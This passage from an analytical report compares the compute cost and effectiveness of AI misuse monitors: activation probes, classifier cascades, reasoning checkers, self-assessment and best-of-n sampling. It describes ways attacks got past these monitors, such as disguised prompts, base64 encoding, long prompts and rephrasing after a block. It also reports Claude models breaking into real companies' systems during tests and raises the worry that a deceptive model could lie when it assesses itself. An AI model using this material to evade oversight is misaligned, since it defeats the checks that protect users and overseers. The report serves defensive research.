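where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$, $W$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. A higher $z_t$ means the exchange looks more dangerous.

If the model has $L$ layers with $d$ activations each, the probe needs about $2Ld$ arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. The researchers use the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, for which the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 54 billion, so the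 probe adds less than 0.001% to its computation.

Training a good probe took more care. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give its verdict while the guarded model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. They first smoothed the scores by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

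This stops a single odd token from triggering an alarm. When the probe is in use, a running average has the same effect, and the system stores only one number.

They also changed how much each token counts in training. The penalty for a wrong prediction at token $t$ gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

so the tokens that look most dangerous to the probe count the most. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one of them later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push the probe toward a useless 50% for both. With the weights, the opening has a low score and hardly counts, so the probe can rate it harmless without being penalized. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, on the other hand, gets a large weight and a large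 penalty. That is appropriate for a system in which one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, which beat the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse. But it flagged harmless science questions more often, so there is good reason to follow it with a second check.

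The probe and the separate classifier also turned out to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either one alone. The final system uses that average for the conversations it escalates:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On the fixed test set, a probe followed by Haiku 4.5 was more robust than Haiku 4.5 alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The reduction was smaller on real traffic. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which normally means scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to Haiku 4.5. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the system used about 0.055 units. That is an eighteenth of the compute needed to run Haiku 4.5 on all traffic and an eighth of the 0.43 units the earlier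 cascade needed.

The table shows the four systems. Compute is relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
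| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals compares the final system with the 0.38% rate from early 2025. The rebuilt version of that early design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The probe saved compute but doesn't seem to have reduced refusals.

### Where the saving came from

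Anthropic reports that the final system is 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four (150 divided by 3.5 is about 43). It is about 29 times cheaper than the original design.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone. It used a newer base model, Haiku 4.5 instead of 3.5, and more efficient inference software. Dividing 43 by 3 leaves a factor of about 14 for the cascade and the probe.

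The escalation rates can be used to check that split. If running the second stage on 5.5% of traffic costs 3.5 on the table's scale, running it on all traffic would cost about 64. The two-stage cascade gives about the same figure (27.8 divided by 0.43). The exchange classifier cost 150, so the newer model and software cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3, somewhat less than the reported 3.

| Source of the saving | From the reported threefold figure | From the escalation rates |
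|---|---|---|
| Newer model and better software | 3 | 2.3 |
| Cascade and probe | 14 | 18 |
| Both together | 43 | 43 |

Either way, most of the saving came from design. A 43-fold saving is equivalent to halving the cost about five and a half times, and the cascade and probe account for about four of those halvings. Anthropic reduced the fraction of requests that get the expensive check, $f$ in the overhead formula, from 100% to 5.5%.

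Falling token prices explain even less of the drop in classifier cost than the threefold figure suggests. The cost percentages measure compute, so cheaper chips and thinner profit margins can't affect them. The trend toward cheaper inference could contribute only through the more efficient base model, which together with the software improvements accounts for a factor of two or three.

Anthropic cut its classifiers' compute from 23.7% of the guarded model's to about 1% in eleven months, while also moving to a more robust kind of classifier. If it had kept the original design and relied on the threefold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, the same reduction would have taken almost three years, and only if the guarded model didn't become more efficient too.

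Some of the fall could come from a change in the guarded model. The 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is Anthropic's rough estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model. When the guarded model is more expensive to run, the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost.

Anthropic has not said how much the first classifiers added to the cost of running Opus 4. It launched the model with them in May 2025, initially only to block help with biological weapons, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the overhead only as moderate. Outside commentators guessed from about 1% to 10%. One estimate of 4% came from dividing an overhead of about 20% on Sonnet by five, because Opus 4 cost five times as much per token. If Opus 4 took only twice as much compute to run, the overhead would be 10%.

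Anthropic's later numbers imply a higher figure. If the final system adds 1% to the cost of Opus 4 and uses 3.5% as much compute as the original design, the original would have added about 29%. Even if the "roughly 1%" was really 0.5%, the original would have added 14%. The estimates may differ because token prices are a poor guide to compute, or because the system Anthropic launched in May was lighter than the one it later rebuilt for comparison. The gap doesn't affect the 29-fold saving in the table, because that compares one classifier with another.

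### Did the cheaper system protect as well?

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

That is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The same number of attempts would have found between one and two vulnerabilities at the two-stage cascade's rate and about four at the original design's rate, so luck could explain either difference. The test conditions also changed. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and gave testers sample questions to practice on. Some of those changes probably made the later systems easier to attack, which would make their results more impressive.

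Bounty hunters may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic seems to have cut the compute by more than 96% with no visible loss of protection, but the evidence that protection improved is weaker.

### Google's version

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for Gemini at about the same time. Kramár and colleagues' classifiers read only the prompt and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to detect in one respect, because a criminal's question about a software flaw can look just like a security engineer's.

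The classifiers were compared by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge each request, scored 2.04%. The chosen probe scored 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handled the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than for either one alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

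They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if those prompts cost as much on average as the rest. The one-fiftieth figure presumably comes from a setting that escalates fewer or shorter prompts.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and probes that worked well on short prompts failed badly on long ones:

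| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe with short training prompts | 88% | 0% |
| The same probe, using its highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44% |
| The probe Google chose | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how heavily to weigh each token, but in a million-token prompt the harmless tokens still outweigh the attack. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens avoids this but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a few tokens that score high. Google chose a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive because the activations didn't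 fit in the chips' memory.

Deliberate attacks remained a problem for every method. On prompts that another model had disguised to evade detection, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's vulnerability rates, since Anthropic only counted attacks that worked on most of its questions. Anthropic's classifiers also read the answer, which gives them a second chance to catch an attack. Google still put its probes into production, and a partial defense is probably worth having at such a low cost.

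### Keeping the escalation rate under control

When the probe costs almost nothing to run, a cascade's cost depends almost entirely on the share of traffic it escalates. If users start asking different questions and that share doubles from 5.5% to 11%, the cascade's cost roughly doubles too. An operator with a fixed number of chips might want a guarantee that this won't happen.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tests many possible escalation thresholds on held-out data and keeps only those that, with 90% confidence, will keep escalation within a chosen budget. It then picks the most accurate of these. An operator can instead set a minimum accuracy, and the method will find the cheapest threshold that meets it, if there is one.

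They also question which cases a cascade should escalate. The usual choice is the cases in which the probe is least certain, but the expensive classifier may be no better at those. They train a second small probe to predict

$$v = P_{\text{expert}}(\text{correct label}) - P_{\text{probe}}(\text{correct label})$$

which is how much the answer would improve if the expensive classifier (the "expert") replaced the first probe. In one of their examples, the probe correctly rated a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes. A cascade based on uncertainty escalated it, and the expert overruled the probe and got it wrong. The second probe predicted that escalation would do harm and left the verdict alone.

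When 35% of cases could be escalated, the method was a modest 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain ones. Pona and colleagues tested it on 1,586 examples, half of them high-stakes, whereas almost all real traffic is harmless. The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the sample. Attackers can violate that assumption, and someone could drive up an operator's costs by sending many suspicious-looking prompts.

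Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did without the second model by building a cascade entirely out of probes. It starts with a linear probe and, only while the result remains ambiguous, adds terms that capture how pairs of activations, then larger groups, occur together. The cascade did about as well as computing every term for every prompt, while using on average only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. But all its stages use the same activations, so it probably loses some of the benefit that Anthropic got from combining two classifiers that miss different things.

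### When a probe stops being cheap

Results on open models suggest that probes can compete with much larger classifiers on ordinary moderation. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached a probe with 35 million parameters to a small Llama model. On WildGuardMix, a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, the probe scored 88.6 on a measure that balances misses against false alarms. WildGuard, a separate model with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.9 but has to process each prompt from scratch.

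*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same answers from an open model with 32 billion parameters. The best text classifier, Qwen3Guard, caught 95% of harmful answers while the model was still writing them, and the best probe caught 91%. The probe wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe answers, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra compute as the probe. This ratio is larger than in Anthropic's example because this probe reads only one layer.

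The advantage disappears if the operator can't read the guarded model's activations as it runs. The text then has to go through another model to produce activations, which takes a full extra pass. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues replayed answers from a 14-billion-parameter model through the 32-billion-parameter model so that the probe could score them. Blocking the flagged answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 50% to 4%, but the checking model was more than twice as large as the one it guarded.

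Only those who can read a model's activations can therefore get an overhead near 1% this way. That includes Anthropic and Google for their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips. A company that rents a closed model usually gets back only text, so if it wants its own check on top of the provider's, it has to pay for a separate classifier to read the conversation. A cascade can reduce that cost, but not below the price of its first stage.

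## When is it worth running a large reasoning model as the check?

A laboratory that has reduced the compute its classifiers need can keep the saving or use some of it to run a checker with better judgment. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total compute on a reasoning model for this purpose. Anthropic has kept most of its saving. In 2026 it added a layer in which Claude assesses its own conversations, which reportedly adds less than 2% to inference compute. Together with the roughly 1% for classifiers, that would still be only about an eighth of what the first Constitutional Classifiers used.

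### A checker that reads the policy

OpenAI built its reasoning checker, Safety Reasoner, for internal use. It trained the model with reinforcement learning on content labeled by human experts, rewarding verdicts that matched theirs. OpenAI can edit the policy without retraining the model, so it often starts a launch with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. A reasoning checker is especially useful early in a launch, when nobody has yet collected the examples of misuse needed to train a classifier.

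The 16% is a share of the total, so it understates the overhead. If all the other compute went to serving users, the overhead was

$$\frac{0.16}{1-0.16} \approx 19\%$$

OpenAI doesn't say which launches reached this level or what it counts as total compute, so the comparison with Anthropic's 23.7% is loose.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of the same idea, in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores on an internal test that requires applying several policies to the same text, and on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries. The ToxicChat score balances misses against false alarms.

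| Model | Correct under every policy | ToxicChat score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety tuning | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety tuning | 32.1% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a score of 52% would mean getting about 94% of the individual labels right, and 43% would mean about 92%. Tuning added 11.5 points to the small model's score, much more than the 2.7 points gained by moving from the small tuned model to the large one. The small tuned model matched GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, though on a test built around OpenAI's own policies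 and labels. On ToxicChat, GPT-5 Thinking was slightly ahead.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy, so a company with a stable, well-understood risk may prefer to collect the examples. It also says reasoning models take too much time and compute to check everything on a large platform. A long policy need not add much to the cost, because it is the same for every check and can stay in the checker's KV cache. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, a 10,000-token policy would cost 8 cents to read from scratch but 0.2 cents from the cache. The checker still has to read each new conversation and write out its reasoning.

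OpenAI partly avoids this with its topic filters, which pass Safety Reasoner only the conversations on subjects such as biology or self-harm. In some cases Safety Reasoner also runs asynchronously, so the user sees the answer without waiting for the verdict and OpenAI steps in afterwards if necessary. Asynchronous checking removes the delay but uses just as much compute.

Anthropic combined a filter with delayed review in 2026, after it discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude. If the transcripts averaged 9,000 tokens, reading all 481 million at Fable 5.2 prices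 would have cost about $35 million, while reading only the flagged 2% would have cost about $660,000. Anthropic had searched a much smaller set in July and missed one of the four incidents, because it hadn't realized that some of the tests had internet access.

A delayed check can also make up for a filter that wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the affected period, prompting it to look for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because Sonnet 5 is a general model, Anthropic could run this check at short notice without training a classifier.

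### Reasoning can make false alarms harder to avoid

In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning makes a checker better by having the same models judge text with and without reasoning first. In both cases they used the probability the model assigned to the word "unsafe" as its score, so they could set the alarm threshold wherever they liked.

Reasoning improved accuracy, but an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for safety classification still flagged 15.3% of harmless cases when it reasoned, averaged over nine test sets. It caught 76.9% of harmful ones. With the threshold raised until it flagged only 1% of harmless cases, it caught 13.8% of harmful ones, compared with 40.0% for the same kind of classifier without reasoning.

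The cause seems to be overconfidence. In one example, the model first gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Mistakes made with that much confidence score as high as correct verdicts, so raising the threshold removes both. Without reasoning, the model gave its wrong answers more moderate scores. Larger models with built-in reasoning showed the same general pattern.

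This matters because almost all real traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful. At its ordinary threshold, the reasoning classifier would catch 77 of them and raise about 153,000 false alarms. At the stricter threshold, it would catch 14 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, while the version that doesn't reason would catch 40.

A first-stage filter reduces the problem. If the filter passes only 1% of harmless conversations to the reasoning checker, the checker runs on about 10,000 of them and wrongly flags about 1,500. The true number of false flags would probably be higher, since the checker may also misclassify the harmless conversations that the filter misclassifies.

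Chegini and colleagues also found that combining the scores with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of each. This should add little compute, because the verdict without reasoning is only one word and a KV cache can save the checker from processing the conversation twice. Their classifiers were small by current standards, and they didn't test Safety Reasoner, which may be better calibrated after training on expert judgments. An operator should still measure a reasoning checker at the false positive rate it can tolerate, because a checker with higher average accuracy may do worse at that rate.

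### A checker that has already read the conversation

A separate checker as expensive as Fable 5.2 costs 7.2 cents just to read the 9,000 tokens of an ordinary request and its answer. Anthropic avoids this cost by using the guarded model itself as the checker. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, called self-assessment, in October. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short hidden instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

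The conversation is already in the KV cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, the assessment takes about ten output tokens and adds less than 2% to inference compute on production traffic. (A full sentence of explanation wouldn't fit in ten tokens, so Claude presumably writes one only for some conversations.)

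The 2% figure is plausible. At Fable 5.2 prices, reading 9,000 tokens from the cache costs 0.18 cents, and a 50-token instruction and ten tokens of output cost 0.04 cents each. The total of 0.26 cents is 2.5% of the 10.4 cents for the request itself. Anthropic's own cost is probably lower, because the cache is still in memory when the assessment begins.

Claude needed training to do this well. Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments, then trained Claude to imitate them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting and labels, and priority scores close to the stronger model's. Processing the full rules therefore takes compute during training but not during each check.

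On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It caught 94% of the conversations with a high priority for human review. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so an error that both models make doesn't lower Claude's score.

Recall also rose steeply with model ability. As 凤凰网 reports, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. A probe or narrow classifier usually has to be trained on a category before it can detect it, so the reasoning model has an advantage when people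 invent new kinds of misuse.

Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks in real time, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who gets blocked learns that the last message triggered the system and can rephrase it until a version gets through.

Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background. Every night it groups the flags by organization and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. Grouping is necessary because a 1% false positive rate would produce ten million false flags in a billion conversations, far more than people could read. Grouping also makes individual misses less important. If an account has three harmful conversations and Claude misses 22% of such conversations independently, it will miss all three only about 1% of the time.

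The system identified more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it helped uncover a group that used Claude Code to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust and then persuade them to make fake investments. Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment revealed some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

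Crimes like these involve many conversations, so a report the next morning can still prevent most of the harm. But instructions for a biological weapon may be dangerous the first time someone receives them, so for those requests Anthropic still needs classifiers that can stop an answer midway, even if they understand the conversation less well.

### Can a model judge its own conversation?

One objection is that Claude isn't an independent judge of its own conversation. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that a small moderation model may reason poorly but is at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak has convinced Claude that it is helping a licensed chemist, Claude may also describe the conversation as a licensed chemist's work when asked to assess it.

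A model that has given a bad answer may still be able to recognize it as bad. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Mariaccia and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a prompt was harmful and, separately, gave them the prompt to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label and behavior were inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, and those of Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than half. Some of these inconsistencies were refusals of prompts the model labeled harmless, but the models often answered questions they labeled harmful.

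This only partly answers O'Shei, because the models in that experiment were given the prompt as a text to classify. In self-assessment, Claude has already gone along with the user, perhaps for many turns, and the jailbreak is still in its context. The real-time test is closer to the situation he describes, and most of the successful attacks survived it. His objection therefore seems strong for skilled attackers who can see when they have been caught, but it is weaker for the many users who don't try to fool the assessment because they don't know it exists.

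Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, so a problem it misses causes harm only if the other layers miss it too. O'Shei recommends a similar combination for businesses, with fixed controls that no model's reasoning can override. This is less reassuring if the model itself is the threat. Self-assessment has caught Claude taking actions that users hadn't authorized, but a model that deceives people in its answers could also lie when it assesses those answers.

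### Does the checker have to keep up with the guarded model?

Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models made better checkers than products built for the purpose. In January and February 2025, they tested specialized systems, including Lakera Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, on the BELLS benchmark, which had 990 plain prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. The researchers compared these systems with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which they simply told to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

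The general models clearly outperformed the specialized systems. Two of the specialized systems, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Some systems had apparently learned to recognize the style of a jailbreak instead of the harm, since they flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it used a jailbreak template. LLM Guard did well on elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests written in base64, a standard text encoding that many language models can read.

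A commenter on the researchers' summary thought the benign prompts were too easy to show whether general models raise too many false alarms. The commenter also pointed out that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles compute, which was "not an expense worth paying at current margins." The researchers replied that a smaller model from the same family could monitor the main one, such as Claude Sonnet monitoring Opus, for perhaps 10%, though they hadn't tested this. That figure is about right if the smaller model is a fifth of the price. The table shows what several arrangements would add to the 10.4-cent request.

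| Check | Added cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model assesses itself from its KV cache | 0.26 cents | 2.5% |
| Reasoning checker at the same price, on 5.5% of traffic | 0.6 cents | 6% |
| Sibling model at a fifth of the price, one-word verdict | 1.4 cents | 14% |
| Separate model at the same price, one-word verdict | 7.2 cents | 69% |
| Reasoning checker at the same price, on all traffic | 11.2 cents | 108% |

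The advantage of general models had narrowed by 2026. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, this time measuring speed and cost as well. The best specialized checkers and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content. The specialized systems typically ran about five times faster.

General models were still better than specialized detectors at detecting jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and fewer false alarms. But the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. On prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, two specialized detectors performed best. Within a family of models, greater capability didn't predict a higher detection rate, although newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms.

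The results for gpt-oss-safeguard also suggest a small checker can be enough, but the rise from 16% to 96% in self-assessment suggests the opposite. The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the difference. For ordinary content, Waibl and colleagues used only prompts that were unambiguously harmful or benign, which leaves a stronger model little room to do better. Real conversations can be long and ambiguous. The larger Claude models may also agree more with the stronger model because they resemble it more.

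None of these experiments keeps the checker fixed while making the guarded model stronger, so they don't directly show whether checkers must improve as guarded models do. A plain request for a nerve agent is equally easy to recognize whichever model receives it. But a stronger guarded model gives attackers more ways to disguise the request, because it can interpret more codes, rare languages and indirect hints. A checker that can't interpret these will miss requests that the guarded model can follow, as LLM Guard did with base64. A checker may therefore need to interpret every request the guarded model can, though not to carry it out, and this requirement grows as models improve.

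Self-assessment keeps up with frontier models automatically because the model checks itself, so the checker improves with every new model. Of the checks covered here that have to keep up with the frontier, it is the only one that adds just a few percent overhead when run on all traffic. But the checker is not independent of the model it checks, which is a good reason to keep a separate classifier as well.

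### Letting the guarded model think for longer

An operator could also use the extra compute to let the guarded model reason for longer, in the hope that it will notice an attack before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the first reasoning models, without training them against the attacks. Longer reasoning made the models harder to fool across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attackers' success rate approached zero. But the researchers also found settings where more reasoning didn't help, and new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

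Later that year, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They used budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model reasons. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more thinking consistently made the models less robust.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen. If each token of reasoning has a probability $q$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak in $T$ tokens is

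$$1-(1-q)^T$$

With a made-up $q$ of one in 100,000, the chance is 1% for 1,000 tokens and 15% for 16,000. A final refusal doesn't help if the attacker can read the text before it.

This problem applies directly to open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning. Companies that sell closed models can hide the reasoning, but people try to extract it. According to 凤凰网, teams have been caught through self-assessment using prompts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models on.

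The benefit also depends on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that inference compute helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. A model trained on manipulated inputs can recognize one and then use its reasoning to apply an instruction such as "ignore commands inside this document." In the paper's experiments, extra compute consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. Even light fine-tuning on attacks could increase the benefit of extra compute, so it makes sense for a company to pay for that training once before paying for longer reasoning on every request.

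Longer reasoning is an expensive defense if safety is the only reason for it. At Fable 5.2 prices, an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents, which is 38% of the cost of an ordinary request and about 15 times the cost of a self-assessment. The operator has to pay this on every request unless something else has already flagged the suspicious ones. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the percentage, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. But many users want longer reasoning anyway because it gives them better answers, and if they have already paid for it, any protection it adds costs nothing extra.

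## What does drawing several answers and keeping the safest one buy?

An operator can have the guarded model answer the same prompt several times and return the answer that looks safest, instead of letting it reason for longer. The first few extra answers help the most. Later ones take just as much compute but add less, and if the reward model that chooses the answer is imperfect, drawing more answers can eventually make the result worse.

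### What each extra answer adds

Best-of-n works because the guarded model picks each token partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt differ and get different scores from the reward model.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 answers will on average score about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. For large $n$, the expected score of the best of $n$ answers grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is very slow.

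Another measure is how often the winner beats one fresh answer from the same model. All $n+1$ answers are equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is best with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the winner beats it with probability $n/(n+1)$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ties can only lower this figure. The table shows both measures and the cost of an ordinary request at Claude Fable 5.2 prices, excluding any charge for scoring.

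| Answers drawn | Winner's score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating one fresh answer | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10.4 cents |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 22.9 cents |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 72.8 cents |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98.5% | $2.72 |

Going from 1 answer to 4 costs about 12 cents per standard deviation gained, going from 4 to 16 costs 68 cents, and going from 16 to 64 costs about $3.50.

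Real scores may be less favorable than the normal curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined 8,192 scores for each of four prompts. For all four, the low scores trailed off further than the high ones, so exceptionally good answers were probably rarer than the normal curve predicts, and large values of $n$ would help even less than the table suggests.

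Scoring can add a lot to these costs. If a reward model had the same prices as the guarded model, reading the prompt and the first answer would cost 7.2 cents, and each further answer would cost about 1 cent if the reward model kept the prompt in its own KV cache. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each answer would add 4 cents per answer, as much as drawing one more answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares scorers that reason first with scorers that only output a number, and finds that the second kind is more practical on a realistic budget.

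### How far selection can move the model

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model would sometimes have written anyway. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-n, works out how selection changes the probability of each answer. When every individual answer is very unlikely, as is usual for long texts, the result is approximately

$$P_n(y) \approx n\,q(y)^{\,n-1}\,P(y)$$

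where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$, $P_n(y)$ is the probability that best-of-n returns it, and $q(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score worse. With $n=16$, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely. An answer that beats 90% of the others becomes about 3 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

Researchers usually summarize the total change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(P_n(y)/P(y))$ over the answers that best-of-n returns. It satisfies

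$$D_{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 answers, the bound on the divergence is 1.84. Since $e^{1.84}$ is about 6, the answers that best-of-16 returns are typically no more than about 6 times as likely as they were before selection. For 64 answers, the bound is 3.17, a factor of about 24. The method is attractive partly because this bound grows slowly, and a small divergence suggests that the model has largely kept its abilities.

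Many earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, using the example of a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Drawing more answers can at most make the system certain to return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of answers drawn. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice.

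For safety, the largest possible change in an answer's probability matters more than the average change. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely, so with 16 draws, a disastrous answer with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most 16 in a million. But the same limit applies to good answers. If a jailbreak leaves the model with a 1% chance of answering safely, a batch of 16 contains a safe answer only 15% of the time, and even a perfect reward model can't prevent an unsafe answer the other 85% of the time.

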